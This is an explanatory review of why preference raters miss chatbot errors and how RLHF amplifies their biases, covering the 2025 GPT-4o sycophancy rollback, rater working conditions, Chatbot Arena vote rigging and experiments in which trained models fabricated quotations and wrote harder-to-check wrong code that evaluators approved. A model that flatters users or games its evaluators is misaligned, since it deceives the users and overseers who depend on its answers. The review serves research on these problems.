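An AI grader scored each brief from 1 to 4 on seven criteria. Briefs written with the panels scored 0.09 points higher on average, after adjusting for differences between the groups. On the second brief, which everyone wrote without the panels, people who had used them before still scored 0.07 points higher and gave the AI clearer instructions. Both score differences are small, between a fifth and a third of a standard deviation.

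Human raters, who scored 107 of the briefs, saw much larger advantages of 0.44 and 0.43 points. Kewenig and colleagues take this as a sign that the AI grader didn't exaggerate the benefit. But the raters saw the briefs with their formatting, while the AI grader saw plain text, and the briefs written with the panels had more headings. Some of the extra credit may therefore have been for layout, though probably not all of it, because the raters saw the biggest improvement in how feasible the proposals were.

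The results on memory are weaker. Only 159 people came back for the follow-up, and they got credit for just naming a topic they had written about. The researchers also didn't register their analysis plan in advance.

### Why an immediate rating can miss the benefit

Participants rated the assistant's helpfulness straight after the first brief. By then they had experienced all the drawbacks of the panels, including the extra 11 minutes, but had little way of seeing what they had gained. Each person saw only their own brief and didn't know how it would have turned out with the ordinary assistant. The better instructions and the better second brief came only after the rating. An honest and careful participant could therefore rate the assistant lower even though it had helped them more.

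Kewenig and colleagues compare this to research on teaching, in which students learn more from lessons that make them work but feel that they have learned less. The comparison seems good, but some participants may have decided that a gain of less than a tenth of a point from using the panels wasn't worth 70 percent more time, especially if they were in a hurry. Their ratings were misleading if usefulness means only the quality of the finished brief, but may have been fair if it also includes the time spent.

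Raters who supply preference labels see even less of the outcome, because they usually don't carry out the task. In the HH-RLHF pair about software that reads books aloud, one reply asks about budget and format. Answering takes the user some effort and might lead to a better choice of software, but the rater has to pick a reply before anyone knows whether it does.

An answer that demands more of the user isn't necessarily better. *Coach not crutch* (Lira, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) found that people who practised with an AI writing tool put in less effort and still improved their writing skill. According to Kewenig and colleagues' summary, the tool showed them good examples, and they later wrote better cover letters without help than people who had received personal feedback from human editors. Effort is useful when it goes into something that improves the result, such as deciding what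 a brief is for, and a rater can't tell whether it did from how hard the exchange felt.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was too sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The release ran from Thursday 24 April to Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

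The update added a new reward signal to training, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI says this signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But the company believes the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It adds that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses" and probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy.

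This is an early assessment of a single incident, and OpenAI published no data showing how much the clicks contributed. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI says memory can make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. Later work by Bhattacharjee and colleagues makes an effect of memory more plausible. They found that placing a short profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 points across 14 models.

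Before the release, OpenAI gave the model to a small number of users and measured their thumbs-up clicks, their choices between answers and how much they used it. They seemed to like it. But if training on users' immediate reactions had helped make the model sycophantic, a test based on immediate reactions was unlikely to reveal the problem. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy, and the release process had no specific test for sycophancy. The company released the model because of the positive results from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

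An earlier post, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help when a user acts on bad advice and later regrets it. However, even later satisfaction is different from usefulness. A user whose weak business plan was praised by the chatbot may be just as pleased with the chatbot a month later if nothing has gone wrong yet.

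## Why do raters miss the errors?

Raters probably miss most factual errors because they don't check the facts, and many raters would lose money if they did. But haste alone would produce mistakes that don't favour any particular kind of answer, whereas many known mistakes favour confident, long or agreeable ones. Psychologists have found mental shortcuts that could explain this pattern, though researchers have tested only some of them on chatbot answers.

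### What checking costs

Suppose a company pays $1 per comparison. A rater who goes by impression takes 2 minutes and earns $30 an hour, while one who looks up the facts takes 12 minutes and earns $5 an hour. Checking can take even longer. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale spent up to 30 minutes on a single claim when they checked the PRISM conversations.

A bonus for accuracy can reward haste if the company pays it for each correct label. Suppose a hasty rater labels 30 pairs an hour and is right 75 percent of the time, while a careful rater labels 5 and is right 95 percent of the time. The hasty rater averages 22.5 correct labels an hour and the careful rater 4.75, so most of the bonus money goes to the hasty rater.

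Fines for mistakes would favour the careful rater, but they would have to be enormous. If the company audits a share q of the labels and deducts F dollars for each mistake it finds, average hourly earnings are:

hasty: 30 × (1 − 0.25 × q × F)

careful: 5 × (1 − 0.05 × q × F)

The two raters earn the same when the chance of an audit times the fine for a mistake (q × F) is about $3.45. A company that audits one label in 20 would therefore have to fine raters about $69 for a mistake on a $1 task. Both raters would then earn just over $4 an hour, and most people would quit.

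A bonus that depends on the rater's accuracy works better. Suppose the company audits 20 of each rater's labels every week and pays a bonus if at least 18 are right. The careful rater would get the bonus 92 percent of the time and the hasty one 9 percent. Before the bonus, the careful rater earns $200 for a 40-hour week and the hasty one earns $1,200, so the bonus would have to be about $1,200 to make checking worthwhile. Each carefully checked label would then cost the company about $6.50.

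Hourly pay removes the reward for rushing, unless the company also sets a quota or a time limit. Raters can also save time by checking only the answers that look doubtful. This is sensible, but it makes them less likely to check wrong answers that are confident and well organised.

Audits also take a lot of work, because somebody has to find out which answer was right. Comparing each rater with the others takes less work, but it can penalise careful raters. If most raters go by impression and choose the Mercury essay, the one who looks up the temperature of Venus will seem to be the bad rater.

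### Deadlines, unfamiliar subjects and unclear instructions

Some companies don't give raters enough time to check answers. In 2023, Bloomberg interviewed workers at Appen and Accenture, which Google paid to review answers from its chatbot Bard (now Gemini). Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’* reports that some earned as little as $14 an hour and worked "at breakneck speeds". Bloomberg also saw documents with convoluted instructions and deadlines as short as three minutes per answer. A rater can do a quick search in that time, but can't check a long answer with a dozen claims.

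Raters may also have to judge subjects they don't understand. According to Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, contractors at GlobalLogic, another firm working for Google, could at first skip prompts that needed expertise they lacked, such as coding or maths. In December 2024, new guidance reportedly read, "You should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge". Contractors were to rate the parts they understood and note what they didn't know. One contractor asked whether the point of skipping wasn't to pass the task to someone better.

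Google replied that raters also assess style and format, and that their ratings don't directly affect its algorithms. This is a reasonable defence if Google keeps the notes and uses the ratings accordingly. But a rater who understands only the layout of a medical answer can usefully judge only its layout. If someone later treats that rating as a judgment of the whole answer, they will mistake good formatting for sound medical content.

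Raters can also follow unclear instructions carefully and still judge answers by different standards. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and practical to a third. A rater who always takes it to mean supportive will pass any test of consistency, even if they regularly prefer kind answers to accurate ones.

Cox (2026) reported in *Inside 'Project Lily'*, for the news site 404 Media, that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to rate and critique ChatGPT's replies to real users. Internal documents showed that part of their job was to make ChatGPT less sycophantic. That gives raters a reason to mark down undeserved praise, but the documents don't show how reliably the raters recognised it.

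Most of these accounts come from workers who chose to speak to reporters and who may be unhappier than their colleagues. The accounts are also few compared with the workforce. The Nation (2025) published an estimate that Google alone may use as many as 12,000 AI contract workers. The reports show that bad conditions existed at several firms, but not how many preference labels came from people working under those conditions.

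### Raters who use AI or don't try

Some raters use a chatbot to do their judging. For *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) obtained internal documents and interviewed three contractors who worked on OpenAI's models. One said colleagues used AI "all the time" and that it was the quickest way to lose the job. Another had used it for "a little boost" and shared what they presented as a termination letter. Mercor, which had hired two of the three, said that its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects and that it immediately removes anyone it catches.

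The documents tell reviewers, who check other contractors' work, not to use AI detection tools because the tools are unreliable. Reviewers instead look for repetitive words, AI-style punctuation and very fast work, and judge the overall pattern. Most of these signs appear only in written comments. A contractor who asks a chatbot which answer is better and copies its choice leaves almost no trace, so the number of dismissals is a poor measure of how common the practice is.

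Copying a chatbot's choice might make some labels more accurate. In Findeis and colleagues' test with planted errors, the fact-checking AI judge did slightly better than the human raters. But if several raters consult the same chatbot, they will share its mistakes, and the company will think it has several independent opinions when it has only one.

Cox also spoke to a contractor for various AI companies who had stopped trying. The contractor either chose answers at random or deliberately picked the worst one to sabotage the training, and wasn't sure how much difference it made. Random choices mostly make the labels less informative, while each deliberately sabotaged label favors a worse answer.

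Public voting sites also have careless and hostile voters. Zhao, Rush and Goyal, in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, tested how much such voters could alter the Chatbot Arena ranking. They treated about 55,000 real votes on 64 models as genuine preferences, then replaced some with random votes. The table shows how three models' ranks changed when they altered 10 percent of the votes. In the hostile version, every altered vote favoured the model whose rank is shown.

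| Model | Original rank | 10% random votes | 10% hostile votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 21 | 21 | 17 |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | 39 | 34 | 28 |
| Mistral-7b-instruct | 36 | 41 | 29 |

(The paper prints the second model's rank after hostile votes as 28 but its gain as nine places, although a move from 39 to 28 is a gain of eleven.)

With random votes, one model rose five places, one fell five and one didn't move. Results should be mixed like this, because random error doesn't favour any model. The three models together appeared in fewer than 10 percent of the contests, so their ranks depended on relatively few votes. Hostile votes helped all three models, as expected.

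Hostile voting is also practical. Although the site hides the models' names, a developer can identify its own model's answers by checking how probable each word is under that model. The researchers' program recognised at least 91 percent of the target model's answers. In October 2024, the researchers also got 100 automated queries past the site's bot checks, and voted for a tie each time to avoid distorting the ranking.

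All of this assumes that 10 percent of votes are bad, and Zhao and colleagues say they have no way of estimating the real share of careless voters. Removing people who often disagree with others wouldn't solve the problem. Four committed computer science students, with clear guidelines and unlimited time, judged answers to open questions such as how to improve the education system, and their agreement was mostly close to the level expected by chance.

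### Three mental shortcuts

A rater who doesn't check the facts still has to choose, and psychologists have long studied what people go by instead.

One possible reason is processing fluency, or how easily someone takes in information. Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easy or hard to read against a white background. People judged the easy-to-read statements true more often than chance, but not the hard-to-read ones. McGlone and Tofighbakhsh (2000) found that people thought sayings more accurate when they rhymed. For example, "Woes unite foes" seemed truer than "Woes unite enemies". The difference shrank when the researchers told people to separate the wording from the claim.

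Headings, short paragraphs and smooth prose might make a false chatbot answer seem truer in the same way, but this is an argument by analogy. The closest test is Hosking and colleagues' comparison of simple and complex language. If easy reading hides errors, crowdworkers should have missed more of them in the simple answers. By the authors' counts, they marked about a fifth of the factual errors in simple answers and about a quarter in complex ones. With so few answers, that difference is far too small to mean anything, and the instruction to write simply may also have changed the content.

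The confidence heuristic, the tendency to take confidence as a sign of knowledge, has better support. In *Intuitive Evaluation of Likelihood Judgment Producers*, Price and Stone (2004) asked people to compare two invented financial advisers who had forecast whether shares would rise. People tended to prefer the adviser who made more extreme forecasts, and to think that adviser knew more, even though those forecasts were overconfident.

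In Warren and colleagues' experiment on chatbot answers, randomly assigned confidence signals had a small effect in the same direction, though people may have reacted more to the signals of doubt than to those of confidence.

People can learn to distrust confidence if they find out it was misplaced, but raters seldom get that feedback. In *Calibration Trumps Confidence as a Basis for Witness Credibility* (2007), Tenney and colleagues found that mock jurors considered a confident witness less credible after learning that the witness was wrong about a minor detail. They considered a witness more credible if the witness had admitted being unsure about that detail.

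The halo effect occurs when one good or bad quality affects judgements of unrelated qualities. Thorndike (1920), in *A Constant Error in Psychological Ratings*, found that when army officers rated their men separately on physique, intelligence, leadership and character, the scores correlated too closely to be believable. In *The Halo Effect*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) showed students an interview with a lecturer who acted either warmly or coldly. Students who saw the warm version found the lecturer's appearance, mannerisms and accent appealing, while those who saw the cold version found them irritating. The students denied that their liking for the lecturer had affected these ratings.

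The best evidence of a halo effect in chatbot ratings comes from Hosking and colleagues, whose raters were more likely to mark an answer as factually wrong when it answered the wrong question. This shows that a bad impression can lower judgements of accuracy, but not that a good impression, such as one from tidy formatting, can raise them.

### Do raters know why they chose an answer?

Zhao and colleagues suggest asking voters to explain their choices, which might make them think harder. But an explanation may not reveal the real reason for a choice. *Aligning to Illusions* cites an experiment by Nisbett and Wilson in which shoppers chose the best of four pairs of stockings. The pairs were identical, yet people preferred the rightmost to the leftmost by nearly four to one, and nobody mentioned position as a reason.

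The paper's own experiment adapted choice blindness, a method in which researchers secretly swap what someone has chosen and see whether they notice. In the original version, people chose between photographs of faces and missed 87 percent of the swaps. For the new study, the researchers recruited 50 people online and gave each 20 pairs of chatbot answers from HH-RLHF. The page changed after each choice, and on half of the trials participants then saw one answer and had to explain why they had chosen it.

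On four of the 20 trials, the page showed participants the answer they had rejected, under the heading "You selected this response as the better one." They couldn't see the two answers side by side or go by a label such as A or B. Participants pointed out only 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9 percent.

One pair concerned why people call Lucifer the morning star. A participant chose an answer that linked the name to the planet Venus, then saw another that described Lucifer itself as a planet, brighter than anything in the sky except the Sun and Moon. The participant praised the second answer for giving "specific and accurate information".

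Not all the explanations were like that. AI raters sorted them by content, and the researcher checked the results:

| What the explanation referred to | Share of the 200 swaps |
|---|---|
| The answer on the page, which the participant had rejected | 21% |
| The answer the participant had really chosen | 34.5% |
| Neither answer in particular ("Good response. I like it") | 35.5% |
| The swap itself | 9% |

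Only about a fifth of the explanations clearly defended the wrong answer. More than a third described the answer the participant had originally chosen, so these people remembered something of it even if they didn't report a swap. Some probably noticed and kept quiet, since nine participants who hadn't objected to any of their four swaps described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards. An explanation counted as detection only if it explicitly said that the answer was not the one selected, so someone who merely criticised the answer shown was counted as having missed the swap.

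The experiment is good evidence that people can write plausible reasons for choices they didn't make. This also weakens evidence from interviews. The programmers in Kabir and colleagues' study said they had missed errors because the explanations seemed logical and thorough, but they may have been guessing.

However, the 91 percent doesn't measure errors in preference labels, because the swap came after participants had chosen. Someone who picked Venus and then praised the Mercury essay would still have supplied a correct label. Nobody swaps the answers in ordinary labelling, though the paper treats unreported swaps as a source of corrupted training data. The paper also notes among its limitations that professional labelling tools often keep both answers on the screen, which would make a swap much easier to notice.

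In the experiment, participants' choices matched the existing HH-RLHF labels only 56 percent of the time. If both groups were equally accurate and made independent mistakes, each would have been right about 67 percent of the time. But this low agreement doesn't show that participants overlooked false statements, because the existing labels contain many errors and because participants chose the "better" answer even in pairs from the harmlessness data, where the original workers had answered a different question.

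### Judgements that change

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that some labels don't reflect a settled preference. They distinguish non-attitudes, where someone answers without having an opinion, from constructed preferences, which someone forms on the spot from whatever seems important. Political scientists noticed non-attitudes in the 1960s, when people who were asked the same survey question months apart gave nearly unrelated answers.

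One PRISM participant rated a neutral reply to "Is Kanye a good role model?" at 87 out of 100 one time and 54 another. The researchers call this a constructed preference, because the reply could seem either balanced or evasive. They found 44 cases in which someone gave identical exchanges scores at least 15 points apart, and classified 25 as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. These numbers don't show how common unstable ratings are, because the researchers selected only inconsistent cases.

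Most of their evidence comes from PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rated how harmful prompts were from 0 to 100. They compared the ratings that the same person gave to prompts with the same meaning but different wording. About 71 percent of the ratings were within 15 points of each other, and 17 percent differed by more than 30. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a more technically worded request for much the same thing.

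Less consistent raters also gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average. When the researchers removed the least consistent raters, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6 percent of prompts. They conclude that inconsistency biases the results instead of averaging out. They may be right, but some of the effect could come from the limited range of the rating scale. Someone who rates nearly every prompt above 90 has little room to contradict themselves, so strict raters will look consistent whether or not they think harder. The researchers acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether removing inconsistent raters would produce a better reward model.

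They also argue that inattention can't be the whole explanation, because inconsistency persisted among people who passed attention checks and varied with the wording and subject. The checks rule out the most careless raters, but not people who read quickly and missed what the technical wording meant.

These ratings measure how harmful a prompt is, so they can't show how often people would switch between a true answer and a false one. A question about the hottest planet has a correct answer, but a rater who doesn't know it still has to choose, and may go by whatever stands out, such as the headings.

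### Fatigue and distress

Tired or distressed raters may judge differently from rested ones, but there is little direct evidence about people who compare chatbot answers. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk rely mainly on reports about content moderators, who review violent and abusive material, often at high speed and with little support. Some firms employ people both to moderate content and to compare answers. Raters can also see distressing material, for example when users write about abuse or self-harm.

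They hypothesize that raters under sustained strain prefer answers that offer immediate sympathy and unconditional validation, and that take longer to suggest what to do. They illustrate the effect with invented numbers. If strain affects 20 percent of labels and makes raters 15 percentage points more likely to choose such an answer, the share of all labels favoring such answers rises by 3 points, for example from 50 to 53 percent.

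They propose an audit to look for changes in raters' choices over a working session, after a run of sensitive prompts, or around events such as new guidelines. Timestamps could show long sessions and short breaks. If choices stayed stable after accounting for the subject, the model and guideline changes, the hypothesis would look weaker. The most direct test would check whether raters prefer validating answers more as their exposure to distressing content grows, but outsiders can't do this because companies keep the necessary records private.

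Even if the hypothesis is right, it is more about raters preferring sympathetic answers than about them missing factual errors. A simpler possibility, also plausible, is that tired raters look up fewer facts, but their proposal doesn't test this.

### How strong is the evidence for each cause?

Of the psychological causes, confidence has the clearest experimental support on chatbot answers, though its effect was small. Warren and colleagues' participants had trouble spotting wrong answers even when the confidence signal expressed doubt. Support for the halo effect is indirect, and the case for processing fluency still rests on analogy.

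Wording alone is therefore unlikely to explain most missed errors. Raters probably miss more of them because they don't check the answers or don't know enough to spot the mistakes, although none of these studies tested this by randomly varying raters' pay or time. Given the reports about working conditions, the time and effort that checking takes are a likely cause, but the reports don't compare the labels of rushed raters with those of raters who had longer.

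It is also hard to tell whether raters miss errors because they make too little effort or because they know too little. Hosking and colleagues told the crowdworkers who marked errors to look facts up, but the workers' majority verdicts still missed most of the factual errors in ordinary answers. Some workers may not have searched, and others may have misunderstood what they found. Kabir and colleagues' programmers also missed many errors that they had the tools to check, but they had only about four minutes per question, so more time might have helped. Time and effort aren't always enough, though, because training a chatbot can also produce wrong answers that mislead evaluators who are trying hard to catch them.

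## What happens when a model is trained on these labels?

Training can turn a slight preference among raters into a strong tendency in the chatbot, an effect called amplification. If raters choose the more agreeable answer 56 percent of the time, the chatbot may end up agreeing far more often, because the reward model consistently scores agreement higher. The theory is simple, and experiments on length and sycophancy support it. There is weaker evidence that ordinary training also makes chatbots better at misleading people who are trying to check their answers.

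### How a small preference grows

Reinforcement learning raises the chatbot's scores, while a penalty keeps it close to its starting version. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, begin with the known solution to this trade-off. If training worked perfectly, the chatbot would give each answer with a probability proportional to:

starting probability × exp(β × r)

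Here r is the answer's score, and β measures how strongly training pushes toward high scores. β equals 1 divided by the weight of the penalty, so a weak penalty means a large β.

Suppose a user writes, "I think the hottest planet is Mercury." The starting chatbot agrees 20 percent of the time and otherwise corrects the user. The reward model scores every agreeing answer 0.25 points above every correction, which by the Bradley-Terry formula is what it would learn from raters who chose agreement 56 percent of the time. Training then multiplies the odds of agreement by exp(0.25 × β):

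| Training pressure (β) | How often the chatbot agrees |
|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 20% |
| 1 | 24% |
| 4 | 40% |
| 10 | 75% |
| 25 | 99% |

The labels are the same in every row. Among raters, a slight preference for agreement only decides close comparisons. The reward model turns this preference into a bonus the chatbot can get for agreeing in any answer, however clear the facts are. Real training only approximates the optimal solution, so the last row shows a limit rather than a forecast. Direct preference optimisation has the same optimal solution, so leaving out the reward model doesn't avoid the problem.

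The result also depends on the starting chatbot. If it had agreed about Mercury only once in 1,000 answers, a β of 10 would raise that to just over 1 percent. Shapira and colleagues point out that training has almost nothing to amplify if the chatbot already gives the right answer whatever the user believes.

### Length in early experiments

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured how much of the improvement in reward came from longer answers. They trained small chatbots (7 billion parameters) on three sets of preferences. In WebGPT, people compared answers to general questions. Stack used online upvotes to rank answers to technical questions. RLCD was synthetic, with a model writing a good and a bad reply to each prompt under different instructions.

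The researchers grouped answers of similar length and compared scores before and after training within each group. If training had improved something besides length, the new answers should have scored higher than old answers of the same length.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length before training (tokens) | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average length after training (tokens) | 230 | 257 | 94 |
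| Labels that favour the longer answer | 56% | 60% | 63% |
| Correlation between length and score | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

On WebGPT, nearly all of the gain came from writing more. Of the datasets studied, its labels favoured longer answers the least, yet its reward model tied scores to length the most. So the reward model had already amplified the preference for length before the chatbot's training began. Singhal and colleagues tracked the reward models during training and found that their predictions stayed uncertain for most pairs. The models made confident predictions mainly where length predicted the label, and most of their confident mistakes came from scoring the longer answer higher when raters had preferred the shorter one. Length is easy to learn, but judging whether an answer is right takes knowledge that a small reward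 model may not have.

The 2 percent figure is uncertain because few of the WebGPT answers after training were as short as the earlier ones. With a penalty three times as strong, answers averaged only 120 tokens, and the share of the gain not due to length rose to 15 percent, which is still small. The stronger penalty barely changed the length of answers on the other two datasets.

In another experiment, the team replaced the reward model with a formula that scored answers only by how close they came to a target length. On WebGPT, AI judges preferred the resulting answers to those of the starting chatbot 56 percent of the time, compared with 58 percent after ordinary training. On Stack, the figures were 59 percent with the length formula and 58 percent with ordinary training, and on RLCD they were 64 and 63 percent. So a reward with no information about quality produced about as much measured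 improvement as the preference data did.

A preference for length among the AI judges could explain only part of this result. When the researchers kept the longest of eight answers from the untrained WebGPT chatbot, the judges preferred it only 48 percent of the time, even though it was longer than the answers from the chatbot trained on length. The researchers suspect that the penalty for drifting made the trained chatbot fill the extra space with something sensible.

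These results show how far length can dominate training, but they may not be typical. Only WebGPT used labels from hired raters, and today's reward models are much larger. Some of the added length may also have been useful, as it is in the detailed answers that win votes on public sites.

### When training rewards agreement

Shapira and colleagues also worked out which labels lead to sycophancy. Under weak training pressure, a chatbot becomes more sycophantic if answers that agree with a user's false belief score higher on average than answers that correct it. Scoring higher on average differs slightly from winning most comparisons.

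Suppose 90 percent of agreeing answers beat a correction 60 percent of the time, while the other 10 percent flatter so clumsily that they win only 1 percent of the time. Agreeing answers then win 54 percent of comparisons overall. But if corrections have a Bradley-Terry score of 0, the ordinary agreeing answers score about 0.4 and the clumsy ones about −4.6, for an average of −0.1. Because that average is below the score for corrections, very gentle training would slightly reduce agreement.

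Stronger training would have the opposite effect, because it favours the highest-scoring answers rather than the highest-scoring group. At a β of 10, a chatbot that started out agreeing 20 percent of the time would agree 93 percent of the time, almost always in the smoother way. Raters who firmly reject obvious flattery may therefore offer little protection, because the chatbot can drop that flattery and produce more of the kind they don't notice.

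A reward model can learn to favor answers that agree with the user even from a dataset with equal numbers of prompts on both sides of a debate, because the bias is toward whatever the user has just said.

The researchers conjecture, but didn't test, that the bias is stronger when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, since that person may believe the mistake in it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' figures for invalid claims about morals and relationships offer some support, because Chatbot Arena's voters favoured agreement much more than crowdworkers playing the role of a user did. But the two groups also differed in many other ways.

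Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement, using trivia questions in which the user suggests an answer or challenges the chatbot's first reply. In one, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and guesses that it can. For each prompt, a model wrote 64 answers after being told to support the user and 64 after being told to put accuracy first. Three public reward models, all trained on human preferences, then scored the answers.

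The reward models favoured correction on most prompts, but scored the agreeing answers higher on average for roughly 30 to 40 percent of them. The researchers next had a different chatbot write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. As the theory predicts, when there were more answers to choose from, sycophancy increased on the prompts where agreement had scored higher and decreased on the others. A public chatbot that had gone through reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic than its starting version.

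This is good evidence that scores determine the direction of the change, but it doesn't show that agreement itself earned the higher scores. The two sets of instructions probably also produced different tones, and the researchers didn't control for length or enthusiasm. The 30 to 40 percent may also include agreement that wasn't sycophantic. In one prompt, the user asks for the chatbot's favourite colour and suggests blue, and in one of the paper's templates, the user suggests the correct answer.

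### What random mistakes do to a reward model

Training amplifies systematic errors in the labels. Random errors don't push the chatbot in any direction by themselves, but they can make the reward model's scores track quality less closely and depend more on length.

*Aligning to Illusions* tested this by flipping a share of the HH-RLHF training labels at random and testing the resulting reward models on unaltered labels. It used models with 86 million and 2 billion parameters. The table shows results for the smaller one.

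| Labels flipped | Loss of accuracy | Predicted preferences that changed | Correlation between length and score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.16 |
| 10% | 0.9 points | 11% | 0.22 |
| 30% | 4.5 points | 20% | 0.29 |
| 50% | 17.4 points | 44% | 0.15 |

With 10 percent of the labels flipped, the reward model's accuracy fell by less than one point, but its predictions changed for 11 percent of the pairs. Most of these changes cancelled out in the accuracy figure, since some replaced a wrong prediction with a right one.

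The gap between the scores of chosen and rejected answers shrank much faster than accuracy fell. Flipping about 16 percent of the labels halved the gap in the small model, and in the larger one it took about 33 percent. A smaller gap hardly changes accuracy, which only measures how often the chosen answer scores higher. In the planets example, where Venus leads by 1 point, randomly flipping about 23 percent of the labels would cut the lead to half a point. Venus would still score higher, so an accuracy test would give the same result. But training would push the chatbot less strongly toward Venus, because the penalty for drifting from its starting version would be larger relative to the lead.

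At 50 percent, the labels contained no information. The ordinary correlation with length was low because the scores had bunched together near zero, but the ranking still followed length more closely than before, with a rank correlation of 0.39. The model can't have learned this from the labels, since they favoured long and short answers equally. The tendency presumably came from the model itself, which would mean that reward models can rely on length when they can learn little from the labels.

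Errors on close pairs did much more damage than errors on clear ones. Flipping the 30 percent of labels where the two answers' scores were closest changed 40 percent of the small model's predictions, nearly as many as completely random labels did. Flipping the clearest 30 percent changed only 23 percent. This is worrying because raters make most of their mistakes on close pairs. But the experiment reversed all of the labels on the closest pairs, whereas a rater who can't tell two answers apart would still be right about half the time.

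To test the effect on a chatbot's answers, the study used another model to write 64 answers to each of 200 prompts. Each damaged reward model selected the answer it scored highest, and the undamaged one then scored that answer. The more labels the study had flipped, the less this selection improved the answers, and with half of them flipped it was no better than picking at random. Yet every damaged reward model gave its own picks steadily higher scores as the number of answers to choose from grew, so a developer looking only at those scores would have thought the answers were improving.

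A more sensitive test, which compared several reward models trained on clean labels with several trained on damaged ones, detected the damage even when 10 percent of the labels were flipped. But a developer normally has no clean set of labels for this comparison, so the damage is easy to miss.

An ordinary accuracy test is even less useful for detecting systematic error. Developers usually take the test labels from the same dataset as the training labels, so learning the raters' bias raises the model's score, as it did in Reidsma and Carletta's simulations.

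The flipping experiments are also limited because they didn't include reinforcement learning, and because the reward model used as the standard, though trained on unflipped labels, had learned from HH-RLHF's existing errors. The paper estimates that these affect 10 to 15 percent of labels. That seems low, since Anthropic's agreement figure of 63 percent suggests an error rate closer to 25 percent.

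### Wrong answers that became more convincing

Longer or more agreeable answers aren't necessarily harder to check. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training a chatbot also makes people worse at spotting its mistakes, using two tasks and two small models from 2023, each with 7 billion parameters.

In the reading task, the chatbot chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it once with a reward model based on people's judgements of such arguments and once with a reward model based on Chatbot Arena votes. In the programming task, the chatbot wrote a short program. There were too few human judgements to train a reward model, so the researchers rewarded the chatbot when its program passed the two easiest tests that came with the problem. They chose this rule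 because their evaluators usually wrote only two or three simple tests of their own.

Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes to judge each reading answer. Ten students with programming experience had 10 minutes to judge each program and could run it on tests they wrote. Everyone earned more for correct judgements, and nobody knew whether an answer came from the chatbot before or after training. The researchers compared the two versions on 250 questions per task.

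The false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted as correct. The team calculated it only for questions that both versions got wrong, to keep the comparison fair.

| | Reading, trained on judgements of arguments | Reading, trained on Chatbot Arena votes | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate before | 42.9% | 40.8% | 31.3% |
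| Evaluators' error rate after | 58.5% | 48.2% | 45.7% |
| False positive rate before | 41.0% | 46.7% | 29.6% |
| False positive rate after | 65.1% | 70.2% | 47.9% |

In all three settings, evaluators approved more of the model's answers after it was trained on these labels, but the answers were hardly more accurate. In the first reading setting, evaluators did worse than chance.

The evaluators seemed to try at least as hard after the model was trained. They used the full three minutes on both versions of the reading answers. On programs written after training, they spent slightly longer (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Most evaluators made more errors on the trained model's output, between 71 and 90 percent of them depending on the setting, although with only ten programmers, the result for that group was barely significant.

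The evaluators' comments suggest why they accepted wrong answers. Before training, the chatbot sometimes invented irrelevant evidence or switched from defending one answer to defending the other. After training, it defended one answer throughout and invented more convincing evidence. In one case it supported a wrong answer about open-access publishing with made-up quotations full of economic statistics, and the evaluator cited the statistics as a reason to agree. Its wrong programs also became harder to read, with fewer functions and more complicated logic. One passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 27 percent of the full set. The version written before training passed 58 percent of the full set but failed the evaluator's first test.

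Wen and colleagues also trained chatbots on true correctness, rewarding only right answers and programs that passed every test. Evaluators judged these chatbots on 160 of the questions. Accuracy improved this time, approval rose only slightly or fell, and the false positive rate rose much less than it had with the flawed rewards. This suggests that the flaws in the reward caused most of the problem. On the reading task, though, the new reward did not depend on the argument, and evaluators often found the arguments unconvincing and said they were unsure, so part of the difference may be that this run didn't reward persuasive arguments.

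Evaluators also had only three minutes for the reading task, although the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which most people would need around 15 minutes to read. With more time, they might have caught many of the errors, so the result applies best to the hurried conditions that some paid raters describe.

### A flaw in the reading experiment

In December 2025, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll published a critique, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They had planned to build on the experiment, but found serious problems in its code. During training, the reward models received the question and the chatbot's argument but not the passage, so they could not check the argument against the text and could only reward it for sounding right.

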